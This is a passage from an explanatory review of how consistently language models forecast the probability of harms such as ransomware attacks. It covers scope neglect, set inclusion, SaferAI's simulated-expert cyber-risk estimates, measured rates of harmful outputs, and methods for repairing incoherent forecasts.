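| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

The total probability can't exceed 1% for any number of requests, because there is a 99% chance that there is no campaign to contribute to. Two forecasters who agree about a single request could therefore differ 63-fold about a million, and each would be right if their view of the cause were right. Real cases probably fall in between. If half of each request's risk came from the campaign and half from unconnected criminals, the probability for a million requests would be about 40%.

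Coherence doesn't settle which view is correct. If a model gives each of n requests a probability p of harm, its probability of harm from at least one of them must be between p and n × p. If p is 0.0001% and there are 10,000 requests, any probability from 0.0001% to 1% is allowed.

Asking for the expected number of harmful requests avoids the problem, because that number grows in proportion to the number of comparable requests, however they are linked. For a million requests, it is one in both columns. It comes from many small separate risks if the requests are independent, and from a 1% chance of about 100 harmful requests if there is a campaign. A model that gives the same expected number for 10,000 requests and for a million has therefore neglected scope, even if its answers assume a single campaign.

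### Higher thresholds and longer periods

For severity, the conditional share depends on how common very large cases are. Many models of disasters use a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is

P(size > x) = C × x^(−α)

The constant C cancels in the ratio of the probabilities at two given thresholds, so that ratio depends only on α. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the probability by 10 if α is 1, and by about 3.2 if α is 0.5. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to an attack with more than 10 deaths, the matching probability for more than 100 deaths is 0.1% if α is 1 and 0.32% if α is 0.5.

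Under other patterns, the probability falls much faster. If the chance of exceeding x deaths were proportional to e^(−x/10), raising the threshold from 10 deaths to 100 would divide the probability by about 8,100. The data may not show which pattern holds, because the most severe attacks are the rarest. A power law must also stop holding above some death toll, since an attack can't kill more people than it reaches.

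A longer period raises the probability, just as a larger number of requests does. A constant risk of 1% a year gives 4.9% over five years. But someone who intends to misuse a network scan will probably do it soon, while the results are still accurate. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the five-year risk is about 1.9%.

### When nearly equal answers are right

A model can be right to give nearly the same probability to a narrow category and a much broader one. Almost every ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital costs it more than $1,000, so thresholds of $100 and $1,000 should get almost the same probability. The same goes for 100,000 and a million requests if a single campaign causes all the harm, and for one and five years if nearly all the risk falls in the first few months. Two probabilities that are both close to 100% will also be nearly equal.

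Each of these cases has a reason for the equality that can be removed. If the prompt states that the requests come from unconnected people who each pose the same small risk, the probability should be much higher for a million requests than for 10,000. A model that still gives both the same small probability is neglecting scope. A model makes the opposite error if it is told about the single campaign and still raises its answer in proportion to the number of requests, because it is responding to the size of the number without accounting for what that number represents.

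A model that never answers below 1% can also appear to show neglect. Asking for the number of harmful requests per million would help separate the two explanations, because the model could then express small risks in whole numbers.

### Measuring the response to scope

A simple measure of scope sensitivity divides the change in log probability by the change in log scope:

sensitivity = [ln P(broad) − ln P(narrow)] / [ln S(broad) − ln S(narrow)]

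S is the size of the scope, such as the number of requests or the length of the period. For a severity threshold, S is one divided by the threshold, since a lower threshold makes the category broader. For types of harm, S can be the number of comparable incidents on record. A sensitivity of 1 means the probability grows in proportion to the scope, 0 means it doesn't change, and a negative value means the model has violated set inclusion.

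The correct value depends on the case.

| Change in scope | Correct sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 independent requests | 0.90 |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 requests, one campaign | 0.10 |
| Threshold lowered tenfold, α = 1 | 1 |
| Threshold lowered tenfold, α = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One year to five years, constant risk of 1% a year | 0.99 |

A researcher should therefore score a model by how far its sensitivity is from the correct value. A sensitivity of 0.1 would be correct for the campaign, but with independent requests it would show severe neglect.

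If the two scopes are close together, changes in wording can easily affect the measure more than the change in scope does. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely it was that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and it gave a probability of 3%. When they asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it gave 10%. Both questions describe the same event, but the probability rose by a factor of 3.3, slightly more than a tenfold change in the threshold should produce when α is 0.5. Gemma 4's probability fell from 20% to 10% with the same rewording.

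An error of that size would shift the measured sensitivity by 0.52 if the thresholds were a factor of ten apart, but only by 0.17 if they were a factor of 1,000 apart. Testers should therefore use widely separated scopes and average over several wordings.

### Scope neglect in people

The best-known studies of scope neglect concern money. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory birds, and the amounts were almost the same whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. These answers are not necessarily mistaken, because no rule of arithmetic requires payments to grow in proportion to the number of birds. People have limited budgets, and some may have been expressing support for wildlife in general. Insensitivity to scope is harder to justify in forecasts, because the probability given to a wider category has to agree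 with what the forecaster believes about the additional cases.

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock looked for scope neglect in forecasts. In early 2012, their team asked one group of forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. They also put these questions to superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how researchers picked superforecasters from the best performers in each year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and put them in elite teams.

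The second-to-last column of the table shows the sensitivity measure for their answers. The last column shows what it would have been if the risk in the second three months had equalled the risk in the first.

| Forecasters | Three months | Six months | Sensitivity | With constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Together, the regular forecasters' answers imply that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and then, if it survived, a chance of less than 2% in the next three. That is hard to believe. The superforecasters' answers imply a 15% chance followed by about 11%, which is plausible because a regime that survives a crisis may be safer afterwards. No group saw both questions, so the superforecasters couldn't simply have made their second answer larger than their first.

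The Syrian question was unusually extreme. On other questions, regular forecasters took some account of the length of the period, though less than they should have. *Better forecasting*, a summary of research on the subject, says that regular forecasters also gave about the same probability for 6 months as for 12, while better forecasters adjusted theirs.

Daniel Kahneman, who had predicted widespread neglect, attributed it to substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The arguments about Syria included the army's defections and the regime's powerful allies. Someone who finds such arguments evenly balanced may answer 50% without considering the time limit. A language model could do something similar with harms. The reasons to think network scans are dangerous are the same for one request as for a million, so a model that bases its answer only on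 those reasons would give both the same probability.

Scope neglect doesn't seem to be inevitable, at least in people. *How generalizable is good judgment* used laboratory tasks to test whether superforecasters judge comparable cases similarly (consistency) and different cases differently (discrimination). They did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and students with no forecasting experience. Responding well to scope requires both abilities, because an answer should change when the scope changes but not when only the wording does. Gemini's answers about India and Pakistan changed when only the wording did.

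### Direct tests of models

Tests of models on thresholds and periods have mostly checked the direction of change rather than its size. Filbry and colleagues published some individual answers to their threshold questions, but these are examples of failures, so they can't show how much a typical answer changes.

Their thresholds were also too close together to reveal much about sensitivity. In one chain, the thresholds for attendance at baseball games were 71 million and 71.5 million. In the widest chain, they ranged from a 5% fall in the S&P 500, a share index, to a 20% fall, which is only a factor of four. Severity scales for harm can run from one death to more than a million.

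For time periods, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes asking how a quantity will change over the years. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the world record time for the men's 100 metres can't rise. This again tests only the direction of change, so a model could pass by giving the same number for every year.

Andrews and Sarkar's long-range questions about share returns weren't nested. Each concerned a single day, assuming the company's shares were still trading by then. A day ten years from now is no broader a category than a day two years from now, so nearly equal answers could well be correct.

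### Responses to stronger evidence

The closest thing to a test with graded steps is a set of 96 questions in OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama's collection of invented scenarios. The questions form four-step ladders in which the evidence for or against an outcome gets stronger at each step, so the probability should keep rising or keep falling.

In English, the models' answers moved the wrong way in roughly three in ten comparisons. Mistral Large did best, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst. Cho and Koshiyama also tested three of the models in nine other languages. The two Claude models had results similar to those in English, but Gemini did worse in some languages. In Japanese, its answers moved the wrong way in 47% of comparisons, which is hardly better than chance.

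These questions bear on scope only indirectly, because they vary the evidence and keep the category fixed. Learning that a student is better prepared changes the information about the event "the student passes the exam", while widening a question from a ransomware attack to any cybercrime changes the event itself. Ordering errors are also less serious here. A narrower category can never be more probable than a broader one that contains it, but the order of the steps on a ladder of evidence depends on someone's judgment about which evidence is stronger, so a model that orders them differently isn't necessarily incoherent.

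Cho and Koshiyama take the result to mean that training after the initial text-prediction stage corrects mistakes with simple rules more easily than mistakes in reasoning over several steps. The same models rarely or never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which fits this explanation. But noise could account for much of the result. If the correct answers at neighbouring steps were just under four percentage points apart, random errors with a standard deviation of five points in each answer would reverse about 30% of the comparisons. The order of some steps may also be debatable, which would help explain why five models from three companies had such similar rates.

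Models respond to evidence when the contrast is large. In a separate experiment, Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of favourable or unfavourable context to a scenario. Switching from one to the other changed the average answer by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) found the same with everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but rain becomes less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang asked for the probability of such a conclusion before and after adding a sentence that either strengthened or weakened it. In all 15 combinations of model and set-up, the average answer moved in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. In 13 of them, the answers moved less when the new sentence began with "Someone said that" than when it was introduced as something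 the model had learned.

The people who labelled the sentences recorded only the direction of the effect, so it is unknown whether these movements were too large or too small. Nested harms are easier to check, because incident records can sometimes give the share of the broader category that falls within the narrower one, which determines how much the probability should change.

Jhang's study also points to a practical obstacle, which is that models asked for a single probability often answer at or near 0% or 100%. If the first answer is already 100%, evidence in favour can't raise it, so the model's response to that evidence can't be measured. Forecasts of rare harms have the same problem at 0%. A model that answers 0% for a ransomware attack can't give a lower probability for a ransomware attack on a hospital.

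When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, the share of answers at the extremes fell by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But the averages generally moved less in response to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points. The same method might produce fewer ties between nested harms and still understate the difference between them.

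## What is known about models' forecasts of harm and misuse?

The studies closest to the scanner example asked language models to estimate parts of a cyberattack, asked them about wars, or measured how often models write dangerous text. None asked a model for the probabilities of a crime, a cybercrime and a ransomware attack and compared the answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about nested harms.

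### Simulated experts in cyber-risk models

The most detailed work comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by state hackers. Each model estimates the expected damage per year from four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

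To succeed, an attacker has to complete every step on a list drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Each step's probability is the chance of completing it once the previous step has succeeded, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole attack. If three steps have probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, the attack has a 12% chance of success.

The researchers wanted to estimate uplift, their term for how much these factors would change if attackers had help from AI. They described the AI by the hardest task it could solve on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if it had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms had ten factors and used five tasks per benchmark,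 so each human expert had to make 50 estimates.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot that asked experts about a group that had already used phishing emails to get into a large company. The experts started from a 25% chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying malware without AI. They raised it to 30–35% with help from the models of the time, and to 40–65% with help from an AI that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. These figures can't be compared with the 2% for the scanning request, because they assume a committed criminal group with an attack already under way.

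Human estimates take weeks or months to collect, so SaferAI also tried getting estimates from a language model. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and gave it five personas to get a range of opinions. One persona is a "Red Team Operator" who leads simulated attacks on large companies and cares about what works in practice.

For each estimate, the researchers gave Claude a persona and the value of the factor without AI. They told it to break the benchmark task into steps and judge their difficulty, then work out how an AI with that level of skill could help an attacker. Claude gave a first estimate, considered what its range of uncertainty would imply, and then gave a final estimate. Human experts in a Delphi study discuss their first estimates and revise them. The researchers used only one round with the personas because a second made little difference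 to the quality of the estimates. A cybersecurity expert then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

Murray and colleagues compared Claude with nine cybersecurity experts on the small-firm ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

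The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because Claude and the experts both knew the value without AI and a probability can't rise above 100%, which limited how much they could disagree. Adding a few percentage points to every value without AI might also have come close to the experts' estimates. The experts are also an uncertain standard. Only nine of the 43 invited accepted, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine could be far from the truth.

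Errors in the factors compound because the factors are multiplied together. If Claude's estimates of two factors are each 70% lower than the experts', its expected damage is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of theirs, an elevenfold difference. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The two sets of estimates also differ in how much weight they give to extreme outcomes. For the human experts, a few possibilities with very large losses pulled the average total risk above the middle half of the distribution, while Claude's distribution was less lopsided. Two forecasters can therefore agree about a typical year and still disagree widely about the chance that losses exceed a very high threshold. Even the human figures may be too low for extreme outcomes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative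 AI Risk Modeling* that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, which probably understates the total when rare attacks cause most of the damage.

The five personas disagreed with each other less than the nine people did. That could be real agreement, but all five came from one model and may share its mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) checked panels of simulated experts against known results instead of human opinion. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the panels' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.87 to 0.95, and they improved as the panels received more evidence. This is good evidence that models can distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. But a correlation stays the same if every estimate is ten times too high, and it can be 0.95 even if some neighbouring estimates are in the wrong order. The panels were also estimating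 benchmark results, which are much easier to observe than crimes.

### Moving in the right direction is not enough

Before using simulated experts widely, SaferAI ran four tests, which Murray and colleagues' methodology paper summarises.

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Predict from a Cybench task's description how long the fastest human team took | The estimates reflected differences in difficulty |
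| Raise the difficulty of the tasks that the AI can solve | Estimated uplift rose |
| Change the attacker's skill or the target's defences | The estimates responded coherently |
| Compare with two groups of human experts | The estimates closely matched one group's trend and reasoning |

The summary describes these results only in words. The figures are in a separate report by Quarks and colleagues, *LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation* (2025).

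The test that changes the attacker's skill is the easiest to mistake for a test of set inclusion. Like Cho and Koshiyama's ladders of evidence, it varies the circumstances and keeps the event fixed. A model can pass it every time and still break set inclusion every time, as these invented answers do:

| Attacker | A ransomware attack | A ransomware attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 0.5% | 1% |
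| More skilled | 1% | 2% |

The probabilities in both columns rise with the attacker's skill, as one would expect. But in both rows, the probability of a ransomware attack on a hospital is twice that of a ransomware attack on any target, which is impossible because the second category includes the first. The hospital probabilities could coherently fall as skill rises, because more skilled criminals might prefer banks.

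SaferAI also checked whether the estimator gave similar answers when different benchmarks described the same ability. It used pairs of Cybench and BountyBench results for the same AI models, and the uplift estimates in each pair were within 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73% in relative terms. Murray and colleagues conclude that the estimator is internally consistent, which is reasonable if consistency means giving similar answers for a single event when the evidence is equivalent. A gap of 3.6 points hardly matters for a step with a probability of 25%, but in the scanner example it would be larger than the 2% probability given for any crime.

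The risk models also rule out one kind of inconsistency. They multiply the probabilities of successive steps, each at most 100%, so the chance that an attacker gets into a network and encrypts the files can never exceed the chance of getting in, whatever numbers Claude supplies. To test whether Claude's own estimates are consistent, a researcher would have to ask it directly for the probability of getting in and, in another session, for the probability of getting in and encrypting the files.

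### When a stronger AI seemed less useful

The comparison with human experts revealed some reversals. For some factors, Claude estimated a lower uplift when the AI could solve a harder task, although Claude was told in the prompt that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues argue that this should never happen, because an attacker loses nothing by having the stronger AI. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, while Claude's fell in places. These falls are compatible with the second result in the table, since estimates can rise overall and still fall between neighbouring levels.

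Some of these reversals may not be mistakes by Claude. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers combined four rankings made by language models and had an expert check a subset of the tasks. If the order was wrong, Claude could have been right to rate the supposedly harder task as less useful to an attacker. Claude's ratings may also reflect how closely a task resembled the step in question. For instance, a puzzle about breaking encryption could seem less relevant to moving around a network than an easier puzzle about stolen passwords.

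The human experts had another advantage, because they saw all the task descriptions at once and could make their estimates rise in order. Models also benefit from seeing related questions in a single chat. The experts' averages were steady, but not all of them were consistent individually. One gave the same estimate for every task, and another gave a value that was a third of the starting value without AI.

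### Questions about war

A few of the forecasting questions from Filbry and colleagues are about deadly conflict. Their two questions about 1,000 deaths between India and Pakistan describe the same event in different words, so they test extensionality, the rule that an event's probability should not depend on how it is described. When the wording changed to "four figures", Gemini's answer rose, Gemma's fell, and the older Qwen 2.5's fell from 20% to 10%.

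A test of set inclusion for harm would compare a model's probability of, for example, at least 1,000 deaths with its probability of at least 10,000. None of the nested series from Filbry and colleagues counts deaths. The series closest to harm is about how much of Donbass Russia will control, and territory is a poor proxy for casualties. One of Qwen's failures among their published examples is labeled as set inclusion, but the questions are whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election and whether a non-Democrat will. Neither event contains the other, and the two probabilities should sum to 100%.

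The same rule applies to their questions about whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In separate chats, the models gave these answers:

| Model | Blockade or quarantine | Neither | Risk implied by the "neither" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 88% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20% | 90% | 10% |

Gemini's stated probability of the blockade is almost three times the probability implied by its answer about the blockade not happening. Gemma's answers differ in the opposite direction, so these published failures don't suggest that models always exaggerate the risk when a question names the harm. The failures show why every question in a chain of nested harms should take the same form. If one question asked whether an attack would happen and the next asked whether hospitals would escape attack, the change of form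 could hide an inconsistency or create one.

### Measured rates of harmful outputs

A forecast of harm is hard to check because the harm is rare and may go unreported, but researchers can measure how often a model produces a harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

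Every request has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it contains the harmful behaviour. A request that a model nearly always refuses can still have a small one, because the reply varies from run to run. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of n requests and each request gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the formula for independent requests given earlier. In practice they can differ enormously, so a small test may miss the requests that can get harmful replies. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets a harmful reply half the time and the rest never do. A test with 900 requests has a 91% chance of including no such request, and the model would then appear safe. A set of 90,000 requests would include about nine, and the chance of at least one harmful reply would be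 almost 99%.

Jones and colleagues estimate the part of the distribution that a small test misses. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. They found that it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

and they fitted the constants c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In this invented example, a test supplies the first two lines and the formula gives the others:

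| Requests | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |

The most dangerous request is likely to be more dangerous in a larger set than in a smaller one. The first tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the highest probability by 10, but the second multiplies it by only about 7 and the third by about 5.

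When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the sizes they tried, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts missed by a very wide margin. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a company deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

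Jones and colleagues calculated these forecasts about models from the probabilities of the models' outputs. They did not ask the models to state a risk, but their measurements could serve as a reference for such answers. The event "at least one harmful reply to the first 900 requests" is a subset of the event "at least one harmful reply to all 90,000", so one could ask a model for both probabilities and compare their order and ratio with the measured rates. This would test scope sensitivity on a misuse question whose answer is at least roughly known.

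The measured rate also limits how likely the resulting harm can be, because nobody can be poisoned by following a model's instructions unless the model writes them. If a request gets harmful instructions once in a million replies, the probability that a reply to it leads to a poisoning in this way is at most one in a million. A forecaster who knows the measured rate and still gives a 1% probability of such a poisoning violates set inclusion.

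The limit is accurate only if the measured probabilities are. For efficiency, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a revealing keyword once the model had written the words before it. The first probability excludes all other harmful answers, so it can be far below the chance of getting any useful instructions. The second may be far above that chance, because it assumes that the model has already begun to comply. Their requests also came from simulated attackers, and ordinary users would send very different ones.

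### What might distort answers about harm

Refusals, the effects of safety training on estimates, and vivid descriptions could distort a model's answers to questions about harm in ways that wouldn't arise with questions about share prices. Researchers have studied parts of each, but the studies above don't establish that any of them makes a model rate narrower harms as more likely than broader ones.

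A refusal is a decision about what to write, so it doesn't show that the model estimates a high risk. *Expected Harm* (2026) reports that models' refusals do not track how likely a harm is. Jones and colleagues found that a model that refuses in one run may not refuse in every run. A tester who sees a model refuse the hospital question once therefore can't infer what probability it would have given or whether it would refuse again.

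Safety training could raise or lower a model's forecasts of harm. A model that has learned to warn users may overstate the danger of a network scan, while one that has learned not to alarm them, or not to tell criminals they are likely to succeed, may understate it. Claude's written reasons suggest that its low estimates in the SaferAI comparison came from doubts about the benchmark rather than from safety training. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts doubted how much an AI that had mastered Cybench would help real attackers, since the benchmark consists only of puzzles. Some human experts had similar doubts. Isolating the effect of safety training would require asking a model the same forecasting questions before and after that training. Jones and colleagues included base models, but they compared how well their method predicted harmful outputs, not the models' own forecasts.

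Vivid detail has the clearest precedent, because people rated a flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than a flood from any cause. Describing a ransomware attack that shuts down a children's ward might have the same effect on a model. Fitting details mostly didn't mislead the newer models that Jhang tested, but those details were about hobbies and jobs. The India–Pakistan questions don't show whether vividness matters, because "four figures" is no more vivid than "at least 1,000 deaths", and the models' answers moved in opposite directions. A vivid description of an attack usually adds conditions as well as emotion, so a fair test would compare it with a plain description that has the same conditions. Otherwise, a lower estimate could reflect the narrower event, even if the vivid wording had pushed the estimate up.

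## Can inconsistent forecasts be repaired, and does that make them more reliable?

Suppose a company refuses any request that a language model gives more than a 0.7% chance of contributing to a harm. In the scanner example, the model gave 0.5% for a ransomware attack and 1% for a ransomware attack on a hospital. The company would therefore grant the request if it asked the model about ransomware attacks in general, but refuse it if it asked only about attacks on hospitals. This couldn't happen with coherent answers, because the probability for the broader category would be at least as high, so any request refused on the narrower question would also be refused on the broader one.

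When the two answers are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. The company could ask both questions and refuse if either answer is above the limit, since a 1% chance of a ransomware attack on a hospital implies at least a 1% chance of a ransomware attack. But a 0.5% chance of a ransomware attack equally implies at most a 0.5% chance of one on a hospital, in which case the company should grant the request.

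### Guards that rely on probabilities of harm

Some researchers want to make AI systems safer with rules of this kind. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design, whose main part is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. A guardrail would use the estimated probability of harm to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

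*Latent Coherence* explains that the Predictor could answer a question by stating a probability directly or by averaging over several possible explanations of the evidence. Suppose the direct answer for the scanning request is 0.5%. The Predictor also gives a 10% chance that the user is an intruder, an 8% chance of a ransomware attack if so, and a 0.1% chance if not. The average is then 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.89%. With a limit of 0.7%, the guardrail would allow the request if it used the direct answer but block it if it used the average.

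Bengio and colleagues introduce the averaging partly because they expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent". Their training method would also penalise inconsistent probabilities, so that a well-trained Predictor's direct and averaged answers agree.

Current models have no such training, but the best of them are fairly close to consistent without it. In *Latent Coherence*, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their averages by a mean of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse, with a persistent inconsistency of 0.35 in log-odds. A shift of that size would turn 0.5% into 0.71%, just enough to change the decision about the scanner. The test used probabilities between 10% and 90%, so errors for rare harms could be larger or smaller. A developer probably couldn't remove them by adding a fixed correction to every answer, because most of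 the persistent errors in the test differed from item to item.

### Asking everything together

The simplest repair is to put all the questions in one prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar did this with their 14 events, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared. Asking about an event together with its complement also made the answers more coherent than asking about each event alone, but pairing events where neither contained the other made them less coherent. Asking questions together seems to help only when their answers closely constrain each other.

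A company that screens every request against a fixed list of harms could easily ask about the whole list at once. Ordinary users wouldn't do this, and Andrews and Sarkar don't expect them to.

Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects. The answers became more coherent when the prompt stated how many of the past 60 returns had fallen in each range. They became much less coherent when the prompt told the model to count the returns itself, start from the resulting proportions and apply its judgment. If the same holds for harms, telling a model what share of recorded ransomware attacks hit hospitals would be better than telling it how to calculate that share.

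The evidence that joint questions make forecasts more accurate is less clear. Jhang tested questions with three options, exactly one of which was correct, and rescaled the answers to sum to 100%. Asking about all the options together improved an error measure calculated after the rescaling, but the study didn't confirm a gain in accuracy. A joint prompt also both shows the model the related statements and has it write all the answers in one reply, so we can't tell from Jhang's conjunction results which of these changes made the answers more coherent.

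### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several replies to the same question can't increase the arbitrage profit on average. The profit measures how far forecasts are from the nearest coherent ones, and the averaged forecasts are at most as far away as the individual replies are on average. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging reduced the profit only slightly because the model's answers rarely changed between runs.

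Asking for several estimates in one reply takes fewer queries than asking several times, but it can make the answers worse. Jhang compared prompts that asked for several estimates with prompts that also asked for a weight on each. On problems about updating a probability, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using or ignoring the weights when averaging the estimates in the same replies changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights seems to have changed the estimates themselves.

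### Moving to the nearest coherent answers

A third repair, projection, leaves the prompts unchanged and replaces the model's stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set. For a single chain of nested categories, this requires only simple averaging. If a narrower category has a higher probability than the one containing it, both get the average of the two. If that average is higher than the probability of the next category up, that category is included in the average too, and so on.

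In the scanner example, only the last two answers are out of order. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, both become 0.75%, making the chain 2%, 1%, 0.75% and 0.75%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives about 0.71% for both. Paleka and colleagues show that their arbitrage method produces this log-odds average when two questions describe the same event. For answers of 70% and 40%, the log-odds average is 55.5% and the ordinary average is 55%. The choice between them hardly matters for moderate probabilities, but matters more when one small probability is several times another.

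Either way, the company would now refuse the request under both wordings, though only just. If it trusted the general answer more and gave it three times the weight of the hospital answer, both answers would become 0.625% and it would grant the request.

The repaired chain is also hard to believe, since equal probabilities imply that every ransomware attack hits a hospital. One remedy is to add what incident records show. Suppose they put the share of attacks that hit hospitals at 5%, and the projection has to respect it:

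| Method | Any crime | Cybercrime | Ransomware | Ransomware on a hospital | Decision if asked about ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | Grant |
| Least squares | 2% | 1% | 0.75% | 0.75% | Refuse |
| Log-odds | 2% | 1% | 0.71% | 0.71% | Refuse |
| Least squares with a 5% share | 2% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.03% | Grant |
| Log-odds with a 5% share | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.11% | Refuse |

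The last two lines start from the same answers and the same evidence but differ almost fourfold on ransomware. With a 5% share, the 1% for hospitals implies 20% for ransomware, far above the stated 0.5%. Least squares resolves this conflict by discarding the hospital answer, because lowering it by one percentage point is a small change on the probability scale. The same change is very large in log-odds, so the log-odds method raises everything else instead. Both results are coherent. Choosing between them requires knowing which answer is more trustworthy, which projection can't determine.

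### Why projection always lowers the total Brier score

If the original answers are incoherent, projecting them by least squares is guaranteed to improve the Brier score summed over all the questions, whatever the outcomes.

The reason is geometric. Treat a set of answers as a point, with one coordinate for each question. The coherent points form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two coherent sets of answers is coherent too. The actual outcomes, coded 0 or 1, are also a point in this region, because a hospital attack can't happen without a ransomware attack happening. Let p be the original answers, q the nearest coherent point, and o the outcomes. Seen from q, the directions to p and o are at least 90 degrees apart, so

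|p − o|² ≥ |p − q|² + |q − o|²

The left side is the total Brier score before the repair, and the last term is the score after it. The repair therefore lowers the score by at least |p − q|². For a reversed pair with probabilities a and b, this minimum reduction is (a − b)²/2.

The next table shows the total for the two ransomware questions in the scanner example.

| What happens | Before | After | Gain |
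|---|---|---|---|
| No ransomware attack | 0.0001250 | 0.0001125 | 0.0000125 |
| An attack on a hospital | 1.9701250 | 1.9701125 | 0.0000125 |
| An attack on another victim only | 0.9901250 | 0.9851125 | 0.0050125 |

The repair always improves the Brier score, but in the most likely case the gain is only about 0.000006 per question. The gap between the best and worst of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested was 0.019, about 3,000 times as large. The repair helps more when a large reversal occurs between moderate probabilities. For Gemini's answers of 80% and 60% about Donbass, the guaranteed gain is 0.01 per question, about half the gap between the best and worst models.

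The guarantee also applies only to the total error, so individual answers can get worse. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5% for ransomware and 0.025% for ransomware on a hospital, and the model answers 0.5% and 1%. Projection moves both answers to 0.75%, which improves the second but makes the first too high. The total error falls, but a company that asks only about ransomware now refuses a request that it should have granted.

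### Repairing one answer at a time

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to repair forecasts when someone asks only a single question. It generates questions logically related to the original, queries a model about each, finds the coherent probabilities that would earn an arbitrageur the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the probability for the original question.

The adjusted forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other, because the system adjusts each question using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system averages the first two to get about 55% for the original question, and the last two to get about 65% for the first paraphrase. Applying the method repeatedly to its own output can shrink such gaps, but the cost grows quickly. One round using all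 ten checks would take 49 calls per question, or about $0.02 with GPT-4o mini, while four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

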